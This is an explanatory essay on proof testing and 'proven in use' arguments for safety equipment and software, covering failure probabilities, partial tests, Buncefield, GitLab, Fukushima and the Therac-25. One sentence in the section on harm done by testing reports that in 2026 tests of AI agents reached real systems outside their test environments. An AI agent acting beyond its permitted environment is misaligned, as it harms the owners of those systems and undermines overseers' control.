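A relief valve can't detect that it is being tested, so testers don't need to disguise the test. But like other standby equipment, it does nothing until it is needed, so it can break the day after a test and stay broken, unnoticed, until the next one. A proof test is a scheduled test to find such hidden failures.

### From a failure rate to a probability

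Suppose a switch is meant to stop the flow of fuel into a tank before the tank overflows. It fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, in a way that nobody notices, and the owner tests it every τ hours. Just after a successful test, the switch works. The chance that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to λτ at the next test, and its average over the interval is half of that:

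*average probability of failure on demand = λτ / 2*

Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this average can also be read as the share of the interval the device spends out of action. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so a failed device stays broken for half an interval on average before anyone finds out.

If standby equipment has 2 failures per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it won't work when needed is 0.0088, or about one in 114. Testing twice as often would halve that probability.

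The formula applies only if demands are rare compared with tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below 1. Otherwise a real emergency may occur before a test reveals the failure. Engineers get the formula's value for λ from test records or, under "proven-in-use" rules, from past service.

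### Failures that the test never finds

The simple formula assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen take this to mean that the test conditions are identical to those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes none, and repair makes the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why real tests miss some failures. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would use it up. Other parts can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or can be tested only by exposing workers to high pressure or toxic material. Sometimes the test method is too weak, for example when a system has two channels and the test doesn't reveal that one has failed.

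If a test finds only a share *c* of failures, the rest stay hidden until someone replaces or completely overhauls the device after a service life of *L* hours. Control Global's *SIS*, an article in a trade magazine, splits the average accordingly:

*c × λτ / 2 + (1 − c) × λL / 2*

Suppose the yearly test of the switch finds 90% of failures and the switch stays in service for 15 years. The failures that the test can find contribute 0.0079 to the risk, and those it can't find contribute 0.0131, for a total of 0.021. The tenth of failures that the test misses accounts for over 60% of the risk because those failures can stay hidden for 15 years instead of one.

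| Test of the switch | Failures the test can find | Failures it can't find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, finds 90% | 0.0079 | 0.0131 | 0.021 |
| Monthly, finds 90% | 0.0007 | 0.0131 | 0.014 |
| Yearly, finds 99% | 0.0087 | 0.0013 | 0.010 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the total by about a third. Testing yearly with an improved test that finds 99% of failures cuts it by half.

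These are averages over the whole 15 years. By the end of the switch's life, the chance that it has a failure the test can't find is about 2.6%, twice the average. The test record doesn't show this, because a switch with such a failure keeps passing, and its owner may have fifteen passes in a row on file.

### Part of the chain or all of it

A shutdown system usually has a sensor, a computer that determines the response, and a valve or breaker that carries it out. All three have to work, so the system's probability of failure on demand is roughly the sum of theirs when those are small. Testing the sensor every week does little to reduce that total if most of it comes from the valve.

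Valves are awkward to test because closing one completely may stop the plant. In a partial stroke test, the operator moves the valve only part of the way, which shows that it isn't stuck. HSE works through an example with made-up failure rates, for a plant that shuts down, and so can test its valve fully, only once every four years. The valve fails 0.016 times a year, giving an average probability of 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 0.032. Partial tests can find failures that occur 0.009 times a year, such as a valve that has stuck open. They can't find the other 0.007, which include a valve that starts to close but doesn't shut tightly. With a partial test every three months, the average becomes:

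*0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 = 0.015*

Partial tests have more than halved the risk, but doing them every hour would only bring it down to 0.014.

A test of the whole chain can also reveal that its parts were never connected. At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, the control room's computer screen showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards, found that the button had never been fitted into the system. Some supervisors didn't know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button. Separate tests of the screen and the valves could have missed the fault.

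### Relief valves as testers find them

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe or vessel gets too high. At the Savannah River Site, an American government nuclear complex, mechanics remove these valves from service about every four years and test them before cleaning them, so that the result reflects the valve's condition on standby. They raise the pressure at the inlet until the valve opens, then compare that pressure with the intended opening pressure. A valve that needs at least 1.3 times the intended pressure counts as failed, and one that needs at least 1.5 times counts as stuck shut.

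In *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements*, Watson, Gross and Harris (2015) analysed 1,447 used valves tested between 2003 and 2014. Twenty-nine (2.0%) had failed, including 15 (1.0%) stuck shut.

The 2% applies to valves at the end of the interval, on average 3.9 years after installation. If valves fail at a constant rate, the average probability over the interval is about half that, or 1%. It may be lower still, because much of the trouble comes from corrosion, which builds up over time. Watson and colleagues say that if a valve goes another year or two without being operated, corroded washers will grip its stem and stop it lifting at the right pressure. Lengthening the interval from four years to six could therefore raise the risk by more than half.

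When mechanics took apart valves that had failed in the tests, they found corroded washers and the wrong springs. The site then switched to stainless steel washers and put plastic caps on discharge pipes to keep out rain and birds' nests. The share of valves needing at least 1.1 times the intended pressure fell from 9.5% before 2011 to 5.2% afterwards. The share that failed outright fell from 2.3% to 1.2%, but there were so few failures that this drop could be due to chance.

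Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects test results from every company producing oil and gas on the Norwegian shelf. These are some of its figures for 2025:

| Equipment | Facilities testing | Average tests per facility | Average share failing | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 4% |
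| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leaking | 68 | 7 | 1.6% | 1% |

Riser shutdown valves cut a platform off from its pipelines in an emergency. Operators report separately whether a valve closes and whether it leaks once closed, since it can pass one test and fail the other.

The relief valve figure is close to Savannah River's, which is encouraging, though the two may define failure differently. Results also varied widely between facilities, and at 14 of the 71, the share of relief valves that failed was above the norm. For riser valves, a single facility does too few tests to judge. Seven leak tests without a failure show only that the facility's failure probability is probably below 35%.

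Conditions on a test bench differ from those in service, so it helps to compare bench results with real demands. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in the early 1980s, eleven relief valves should have opened at between 1,080 and 1,100 pounds per square inch. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-82*, none opened until the pressure reached 1,180, and then three did. Bench tests of valves from other plants showed the same upward drift in opening pressure.

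Those three valves opened at less than 1.1 times the intended pressure, which would count as a pass at Savannah River. Nuclear plants set a much tighter limit, and NRC's *Issue 165* reports that most of their safety and relief valves fell outside a 1% tolerance. It is more worrying that all eleven valves at Hatch opened late together. If each valve had, say, an independent 5% chance of opening late, this would essentially never happen. The valves must have had a shared cause of delay, which a calculation that treats backup valves as independent leaves out.

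Even a new valve may not work. *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions* (Bukowski, Gross and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research that found metal parts sticking together slightly in about half of new relief valves with stainless steel trim. These valves need extra pressure to open, possibly enough to fail their test. The simple formula assumes that the device works at the start of each interval.

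### Breaking live services on purpose

Online services have standby equipment too, such as spare servers that take over when others fail. Netflix began testing its spares around 2010 with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random while customers are using the service. The company later extended this practice, known as chaos engineering, to simulate slow connections and the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, where its servers run.

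Netflix limits the damage by running Chaos Monkey during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In later experiments, engineers exposed only a small share of users to the injected failure and compared them with a similar unexposed group. They mainly measured how many people managed to start a video. If that number fell too far in the exposed group, the experiment stopped automatically.

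Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. Some take real systems offline, and others involve imagined events, such as an earthquake that cuts off headquarters. They test people as well as machines, for example by checking whether a team can restore a service when the colleague who usually does it is unreachable.

It is hard to tell how much such exercises reduce real outages. A comparison with an unexposed group shows how users fare under the planted failure, but not how often real failures will take the same form. In September 2015, Amazon's Virginia region had a serious outage, and Netflix reported only a brief disruption, which it credited to its practice at moving traffic between regions. The control worked in a real outage, but this is one event, described by the company itself. Companies that can risk breaking their own servers are also probably more reliable to begin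 with, so comparing their outages with other companies' wouldn't show how much the exercises helped.

A more common precaution is the canary test, described in Google's *Testing for Reliability*. Engineers install a new version of the software on a few servers, wait, and then upgrade the rest or go back to the old version. Google says this isn't really a test, because the new version faces only whatever live traffic arrives. The canary test instead provides a short operating history. If the new version handles 10,000 independent requests without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 3 in 10,000, but only for the kinds of request that arrived during the wait. For example, a fault in the code that handles a failed disk won't show up unless a disk fails.

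### Backups that nobody had restored

A backup is standby equipment as well, and the demand on it is a restoration. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a backup database. He or she deleted the files on the main database server by mistake, and about 300 gigabytes were gone before the engineer stopped the command. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when the staff looked for another copy:

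- The second database server was no use, because the engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- The store for daily backups was empty. The backup program was version 9.2, the database was version 9.6, and the program stopped with an error every time.
- The company had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
- A snapshot of the whole database existed, but its purpose was to supply data to a test site.

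The failing backup program emailed error messages, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The staff therefore had a record of backups with no reported errors, and did not know that both the backup and its email alarm had failed.

The snapshot worked, probably because people used it. GitLab copied its database to the test site every day, so someone would have noticed a failure there. An engineer had also made a copy about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated experiment. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six. It lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

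Restoring the service took over 18 hours, mostly because copying data from the test site's cheap disks was slow. A practice restoration would have revealed both the slow disks and the empty store. Nobody had tried one because, GitLab said, "there was no ownership" of the procedure. The company then planned to test restoration automatically and to name an owner for keeping data safe.

### When the test does the damage

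Tests also take protection out of service, wear out equipment and give people a chance to make mistakes. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The tank had a gauge that staff monitored from the control room and a separate high-level switch, which was supposed to sound an alarm and stop the flow if the gauge failed. At 3:05 that morning the gauge stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August. The switch did not trigger, and petrol began to spill from the roof about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck.

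The switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal use. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which set off the alarm just as a full tank would. The lever could also drop below horizontal, because the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low levels. In that position, a high-level switch was disabled. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal between tests.

The COMAH Competent Authority found that the installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. After the periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The manufacturer had not explained what the padlock was for, and nobody at the depot knew. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other sites with similar switches to lock the lever after every test.

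More frequent testing would not have found this fault, because a technician who raises a fallen lever will hear the alarm, record a pass and let the lever fall again. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the switch passed maintenance tests, but the operating staff said, correctly, that it did not work. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever dropping below the horizontal, so nobody has to understand the padlock's purpose.

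Some harm from testing can go into the formula. If each test takes the switch out of service for *d* hours while the plant keeps running, the average probability of failure on demand, assuming a perfect test, is about:

*λτ / 2 + d / τ*

The total is lowest when τ is √(2*d*/λ). With 2 failures per million hours and four hours per test, the best interval is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, which gives a probability of 0.004. Yearly testing gives 0.009, and weekly testing is worse, at 0.024. The owner can avoid most of the risk that testing adds by testing while the plant is shut down or by arranging other protection during the test.

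If a mistake in one test in 100 leaves the switch disabled until the next test, that adds 0.01 to the probability that the switch fails when needed, however often the owner tests. With yearly tests, this more than doubles the risk. The magazine Operations Engineer recommends making the return to normal part of the test and having a second person check it.

Experiments on live services can cause harm beyond what is being tested. This happened in 2026, when tests of AI agents reached real systems outside their test environments.

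### The cost of not testing

For the switch whose yearly test finds 90% of failures, the probability of failure on demand is about 0.03 if we again assume that one test in 100 disables it until the next. Without any testing, the probability would average about 0.12 over 15 years. If a demand comes once in ten years and each failure to respond causes £100 million of damage, the expected loss is about £300,000 a year with testing and £1.2 million without, so testing is well worth it despite occasional mistakes. But if technicians misunderstand a padlock and leave the switch disabled after every test, the expected loss is £10 million a year, and the owner would do better not to test at all.

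Skipping a test saves money immediately, but the added risk is hard to see. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed offshore facilities nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The safety-critical part of the backlog fell somewhat, but several facilities still missed their own schedules for safety-critical maintenance. The τ in the formula is the actual time between tests, even when it differs from the scheduled interval.

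Finding the failure that mattered at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 would have required an unusual test. Reactor Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a shut-down reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back down, as long as the valves on those pipes are open. The tsunami of 11 March knocked out both the emergency generators and the batteries, and *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* explains that the loss of battery power made the valves close. That would be the safe response to a broken steam pipe, but here it cut off the condenser when the reactor most needed cooling.

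An analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization found that Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started running within an hour of the tsunami. TEPCO (2011), the plant's owner, cited this finding in its reply to a newspaper report.

A test with the batteries working could have shown that the valves opened and the condenser cooled the reactor, but it would not have revealed this failure. To find it, engineers would have had to cut the power to the valve controls on purpose, perhaps during a refuelling shutdown, or trace the same sequence through the circuit diagrams. Either check could have given the owner years to change the design and to teach operators that when the batteries failed, the condenser had probably stopped too.

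## Operating histories checked against independent counts

Engineers sometimes want to build a safety system around a part that has run for years without trouble but was not developed to a safety standard. The standards allow this if the user can show that the part is "proven in use". The operating history then replaces much of the evidence that the developer would otherwise have to produce, so the standards set conditions on that history. One condition is that the record includes every failure. Checking this requires a second count by someone else, because a missing failure leaves no trace in the record.

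### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. An industry group's guide, the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), calls the requirements "very demanding" and lists the minimum that a user must have:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data, which separates dangerous failures from safe ones
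- a way to judge from the data whether the device suits its intended use
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable
- a record of the hours in use
- evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and controls changes
- a record of every revision of the device's built-in software
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the data

A supplier may do the assessment, but the user remains responsible for it. According to a help page from the automation company Omron, if the new conditions of use differ at all from the old ones, the user must also show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough.

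Operating history from comparable conditions is hard to find for equipment that has to work in an emergency. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, gives the example of a temperature sensor that works in extreme environments and must keep working in even more extreme ones when something goes wrong. Ten years of normal operation may include no time in those more extreme environments.

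ISO 26262, the car industry's version of the standard, has a similar rule. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that a developer may skip the standard's whole development process only in exceptional cases, and that a common exception is a part argued to be proven in use. The part may come from another car model, another industry or off the shelf.

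The design must also stay the same. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software and the processor chip must be identical to those in the record, which must cover a long period, such as a year or more. A company that retrains its pedestrian detector every month will therefore never have a long enough record for any version.

### How many hours are enough

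Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures that IEC 61508 suggests for software that already exists. For 95% confidence, with no failures, they are:

| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Demands needed | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
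| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

This is the rule of three applied to the strict end of each band. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, so its figures are a tenth as large. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, gives a possible reason for using the strict end. A part is usually only one of several in a safety function, so it should use only a tenth of the allowance.

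Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than three times the hours required at the lenient end of the SIL 3 range but only a third of those required at the strict end, so the choice of end can decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

ISO 26262 sets a lower rate but asks for less confidence that the part meets it. At ASIL D, its strictest level, Schildbach gives the limit as one incident per billion hours, a tenth of the target for random hardware failures in a new design. Analog Devices notes that the standard requires only 70% confidence. The hours needed are then:

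*hours = k / allowed failure rate*

With no failures, *k* is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 1.2 for 70%. One failure raises these values to 4.7 and 2.4 respectively. An ASIL D claim with no incidents therefore needs about 1.2 billion hours at 70% confidence. A million cars driven an hour a day would reach that total in a little over three years.

If the required hours are set for 70% confidence, a part that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 30% chance of completing them without a failure, and a part that fails twice as often has a 9% chance. At 95% confidence, those chances are 5% and 0.25%.

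For SIL 3 and 4, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends far fewer hours, only one million, with at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed records of even minor changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) points out that the standard doesn't explain these numbers. A million hours without a failure supports an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is good enough only for SIL 1 in IEC 61508. Nearly all the remaining confidence needed for SIL 3 or 4 would have to come from the safety analysis.

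### Software that has always worked

Software doesn't wear out, and if it fails once, it will fail every time the same circumstances recur, so it isn't obvious that it has a failure rate. Schäbe and Braband argue that it can behave as if it does. If a program contains many faults, and random events outside the program trigger each one rarely and independently of the others, Grigelionis's theorem implies that failures arrive at an approximately constant average rate, as the hourly calculations assume.

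They conclude that engineers can use these calculations under three conditions. The environment must be typical of the intended use and not change significantly. Somebody must be able to observe every failure and must record it. The record must also show how long each unit was in use and when it was out of service. If a developer fixes a bug, the result usually counts as a different component.

Daniels and Tudor think that most software doesn't meet the assumption of a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure before it fails on 29 February 2020.

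More copies wouldn't help with the leap-year fault. A thousand copies started on the same day would log 35 million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 2, and then all fail together. None of those hours would fall on a leap day, the only demand that matters for this fault.

Tudor's company develops tools for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, and the paper recommends formal methods as the alternative. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but it doesn't weaken the examples, which readers can check.

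Ladkin and Littlewood accept the calculations for some kinds of software. Some reactor protection systems, for instance, start from the same state each time, read their sensors for a short period, respond and then reset. One use has no effect on the next, so each can count as a separate trial. But when an operating system runs for months, everything it receives between starting up and shutting down counts as a single input, and that exact sequence will probably never occur again.

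They also insist that future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. Some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. The maker leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they aren't normal use. If a new customer's equipment sends that combination now and then, the software will stop doing its job, even though the customer's inputs match the record in every other respect.

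Taken literally, this requirement would rule out nearly every proven-in-use claim. Schäbe and Braband ask only that the assumptions be plausible and hold approximately, which seems more practical. But somebody then has to know which differences matter, and even the developer may not know. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors planted a fault by switching on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free operation in places with good GPS reception would have revealed this dependence.

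The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband ask what its makers could have claimed about its safety the day before the first incident. They estimate that the eleven machines had given about 50,000 treatments by then, and they count each treatment as an hour of operation, which is probably generous. The total is a sixth of the 300,000 hours they require for SIL 1.

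The Therac-25's failure rate may also have changed over time. One of its faults appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. By the rule of three, 50,000 clean treatments would give an upper bound of 6 overdoses per 100,000. On the same estimates, the next 50,000 treatments included six overdoses, twice that bound. The counts are too rough to prove that the rate rose, but a fault that only experienced operators can trigger would make it rise as operators gained practice.

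The other failure involved navigation equipment for the Ariane 4 rocket. Schäbe and Braband assume that it worked without error on all 116 of the rocket's flights up to 2003. The designers of Ariane 5 reused the equipment with its software and tested it less because of its good record. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the horizontal acceleration was greater than on Ariane 4, and a number became too large for the software to convert, so the main and backup computers both crashed. At about an hour per flight, Ariane 4's record was far too short to support any SIL, but even a record a thousand times as long would not have shown that the equipment worked on Ariane 5's flight path, because Ariane 4 never flew it.

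Manufacturers nonetheless make strong claims from such records. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls working for the NRC between 2008 and 2010 on a proposal to use existing software in new American power reactors. The companies argued that the software was suitable because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

Standards committees have disagreed about how to treat operating history as evidence. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that the German national committee considered the criteria in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 inappropriate. A later specification from IEC (2016) covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The aircraft software standard DO-178C gives no method for predicting failure rates, because its writers had no confidence in the results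 of the available methods.

### Failures missing from the record

All these calculations assume that the record is complete. Ladkin and Littlewood say that failure detection must be perfect, even for failures hidden by other failures. Analog Devices lists several reasons why real records are incomplete. A backup may take over so smoothly that nobody notices the failure. Users may not report failures that do little harm. A software glitch can disappear before anyone can reproduce it, and people are used to putting up with glitches.

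The count of operating hours can also be wrong, because some of the units a manufacturer ships are kept as spares and others run for only part of the day. In his dissertation on the car industry's rules, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, Schlummer (2012) worked out separate mileage distributions for different versions of a car series, such as diesel saloons and four-wheel-drive estates. He criticised the standard's approach and developed an alternative based on how parts behave in the field.

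These errors mostly make a part look better than it is, and their effects multiply. In an invented example, a manufacturer shipped 10,000 safety switches a year ago and has heard of no failures. Counting every hour since then gives 88 million hours, nearly three times what SIL 2 requires. If a fifth of the switches are spares and the rest run for eight hours a day, the true figure is 23 million. If users also report only 40% of failures, the record provides about as much evidence as 9 million hours with full reporting, which is enough for SIL 1 but far short of SIL 2.

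An independent count is the best way to estimate the share of failures that users report. Suppose the manufacturer's file lists 40 failures of an earlier model of the switch, and a chain of repair shops, which keeps its own records, lists 60. If 24 failures are on both lists, the manufacturer heard about 24 of the repair shops' 60, or 40%. The error-seeding formula, with the repair shops' list in place of the seeded defects, then gives a total of 40 × 60 / 24, or 100 failures. With only 60 failures to check, the reporting rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 53%.

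The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists will probably include failures that injure somebody and omit those that fix themselves, so the formula overestimates the reporting rate and underestimates the total number of failures. It works better when applied separately to serious and minor failures, but no pair of lists can reveal failures that nobody noticed.

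If the manufacturer's file shows no failures, a second list is useful mainly when it contains one, because a single genuine failure there proves that the file is incomplete. If both lists are empty, the reporting rate can't be calculated, because it would be zero divided by zero. The manufacturer could instead plant a known failure, for example by sending a few customers faulty but harmless switches, and see whether it reaches the file. GitLab could have discovered that its backup error messages weren't arriving by making one backup fail on purpose.

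### Comparing records with and without the control

Operating histories can also be used to compare organisations that have a control with those that don't. This doesn't require an absolute failure rate, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Security Decision Science's *Measuring Control Effectiveness* demonstrates this problem using simulated data, where the true effect is known because the programmer chose it.

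The simulation has 200 organisations, some of which install software that monitors their computers for signs of attack. The software reduces incidents by 30%. But organisations with good overall security are more likely to install it, and they would have had fewer incidents anyway. On average, organisations with the software have 3.7 incidents a year and those without it have 8.2, so a simple comparison overstates the reduction as 55%.

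Comparing only organisations with similar levels of general security lowers the estimate to 43%, which is still too high. One reason is that organisations within each group still differ. Another is that the simulation rounds the number of incidents down to a whole number for organisations that have the software, which makes the software somewhat more effective than the stated 30%.

Real data can also be biased in the opposite direction. Security Decision Science notes that organisations often put controls where the danger is greatest. A firewall at the most heavily attacked point in a network will probably have more incidents behind it than a rarely attacked part with no firewall.

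A comparison over time also needs a second group. In another simulation on the same page, a company introduces an extra login check, and incidents fall by 4.0 a month. But incidents were already falling everywhere, and they fall by 1.7 at a similar company without the check. Subtracting that drop gives an estimated effect of 2.3, close to the true effect of 2.0.

Neither correction helps if the control changes how many incidents people notice. Suppose a company suffers ten break-ins a year and notices two of them. It installs monitoring software that prevents three of the ten and detects 80% of the rest. The company now records 5.6 break-ins a year on average, nearly three times as many as before, although the real number has fallen from ten to seven. A manager who looked only at these records would conclude that the software had made things worse. To see the improvement, the manager would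 need a count that doesn't depend on the software, such as the number of times the company's stolen data turned up for sale.

### Failures that outsiders count

An operating history is much stronger evidence when failures are impossible to hide and someone other than the owner investigates them, as with airliner crashes. Daniels and Tudor reject most statistics on software reliability, but they rely on the airliner record themselves. When they wrote, DO-178C and its predecessor had been in use for nearly 30 years, and the world had about 27,000 commercial jets. In that time, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to these standards and failed to meet its requirements.

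This record is probably close to complete, but its wording excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor also mention two Airbus A320s that overran runways partly because of requirements that the software implemented correctly. They conclude that requirements are the weak link. The record therefore supports a claim about programmers who follow the standard, but these accidents still count as failures for a passenger who wants to know whether the aircraft is safe.

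Even the world's entire jet fleet provides only limited evidence about very rare failures. If 27,000 jets each flew an assumed 3,000 hours a year, they would log 81 million hours a year. They would have to fly for 37 years without a failure, all running the same software, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

Self-driving cars also build up evidence quickly, because every pedestrian and every red light is a demand. A crash with another car can also leave a record outside the company, since the other driver, an insurer or the police may report it. But serious crashes are rare, and Daniels and Tudor, citing Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), say that a statistically significant result takes a very large amount of driving.

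The number of miles a self-driving fleet needs to show that it crashes less often than human drivers depends on the kind of crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have a minor crash every 500,000 miles and a fatal one every 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, drives 50 million miles a year in total. By the rule of three, the fleet could show that it has minor crashes less often than human drivers after 1.5 million miles without one, which would take 11 days. For fatal crashes, it would need 300 million miles without one, which would take six years.

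The minor crashes would be useful evidence, but they can't replace the fatal ones in this calculation. A car could reliably avoid scrapes in car parks and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side across a motorway. The comparison must also involve similar roads and weather, and count crashes the same way for both groups. If the company reports every scratch while human drivers report only half of theirs, the cars' crash rate relative to human drivers will look twice as high as it is.

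Schildbach also points out that, strictly speaking, nobody may change the system during such a six-year test, and he doubts that driving enough miles can be the main way to validate automated cars. If the company updates the software every month, each version will be driven only about 4 million miles. To count the earlier miles, the company would have to show that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old version's operating history can't show that.

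## Accidents that followed clean records

A new version of a product can be less safe than the old one even if both run the same software. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, for example, reused software from the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20. One of the faults that later killed patients was already in the Therac-20, where it had injured nobody.

The Therac-25 overdoses, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, the Challenger disaster and the Texas City refinery explosion all came after people had taken past success as evidence of safety. A safety control's failure enters the record only if the control is needed, it doesn't work, the failure has a visible effect, and someone notices and records it. The record was misleading at a different one of these steps in each case.

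### Interlocks that hid a software fault

Machines like the Therac-25 treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbs much of the radiation before it reaches the patient. The main danger is that the machine fires the strong beam without the filter in place.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how the machine overdosed two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software ignored most changes during that time, so the machine moved its parts into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. Both patients died. The first should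 have received 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he got 16,500 to 25,000. The machine displayed an underdose because its radiation detectors couldn't measure such a strong beam.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but it also had hardware interlocks, which could stop the beam independently of the software. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students started using it, and then not at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, worked out that the students' unusual mistakes and corrections were triggering the software fault, and that the protective circuits were keeping the beam off.

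The Therac-20's software failures went unrecognized because the interlocks prevented any harm and a blown fuse doesn't look like a software problem. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It is less clear whether the Therac-20's good record also persuaded AECL to drop the interlocks from the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner couldn't get detailed information about how the company developed its software, and nobody officially investigated the accidents, so their account relies on lawsuits, letters and government files.

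The students were injecting faults without knowing it, but nobody was checking which part of the machine caught them. When a machine has several layers of protection, a test of the whole machine can succeed even if one layer has failed. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, thinks that standard testing would most likely have missed the known software faults. But a tester didn't need to find them. With no patient in the room, the tester could have forced the Therac-25 into the dangerous combination of settings to see whether anything besides the software would stop the beam. (This test is an inference from the accidents.)

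AECL did plant some faults, but probably the wrong kind. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of the turntable, which carries the filter and other parts. They deliberately introduced the switch errors they suspected, found real weaknesses and fixed them. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen at least 100,000-fold, although it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wasn't sure what had caused the overdose. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They didn't suspect an overdose, partly because of AECL's claim.

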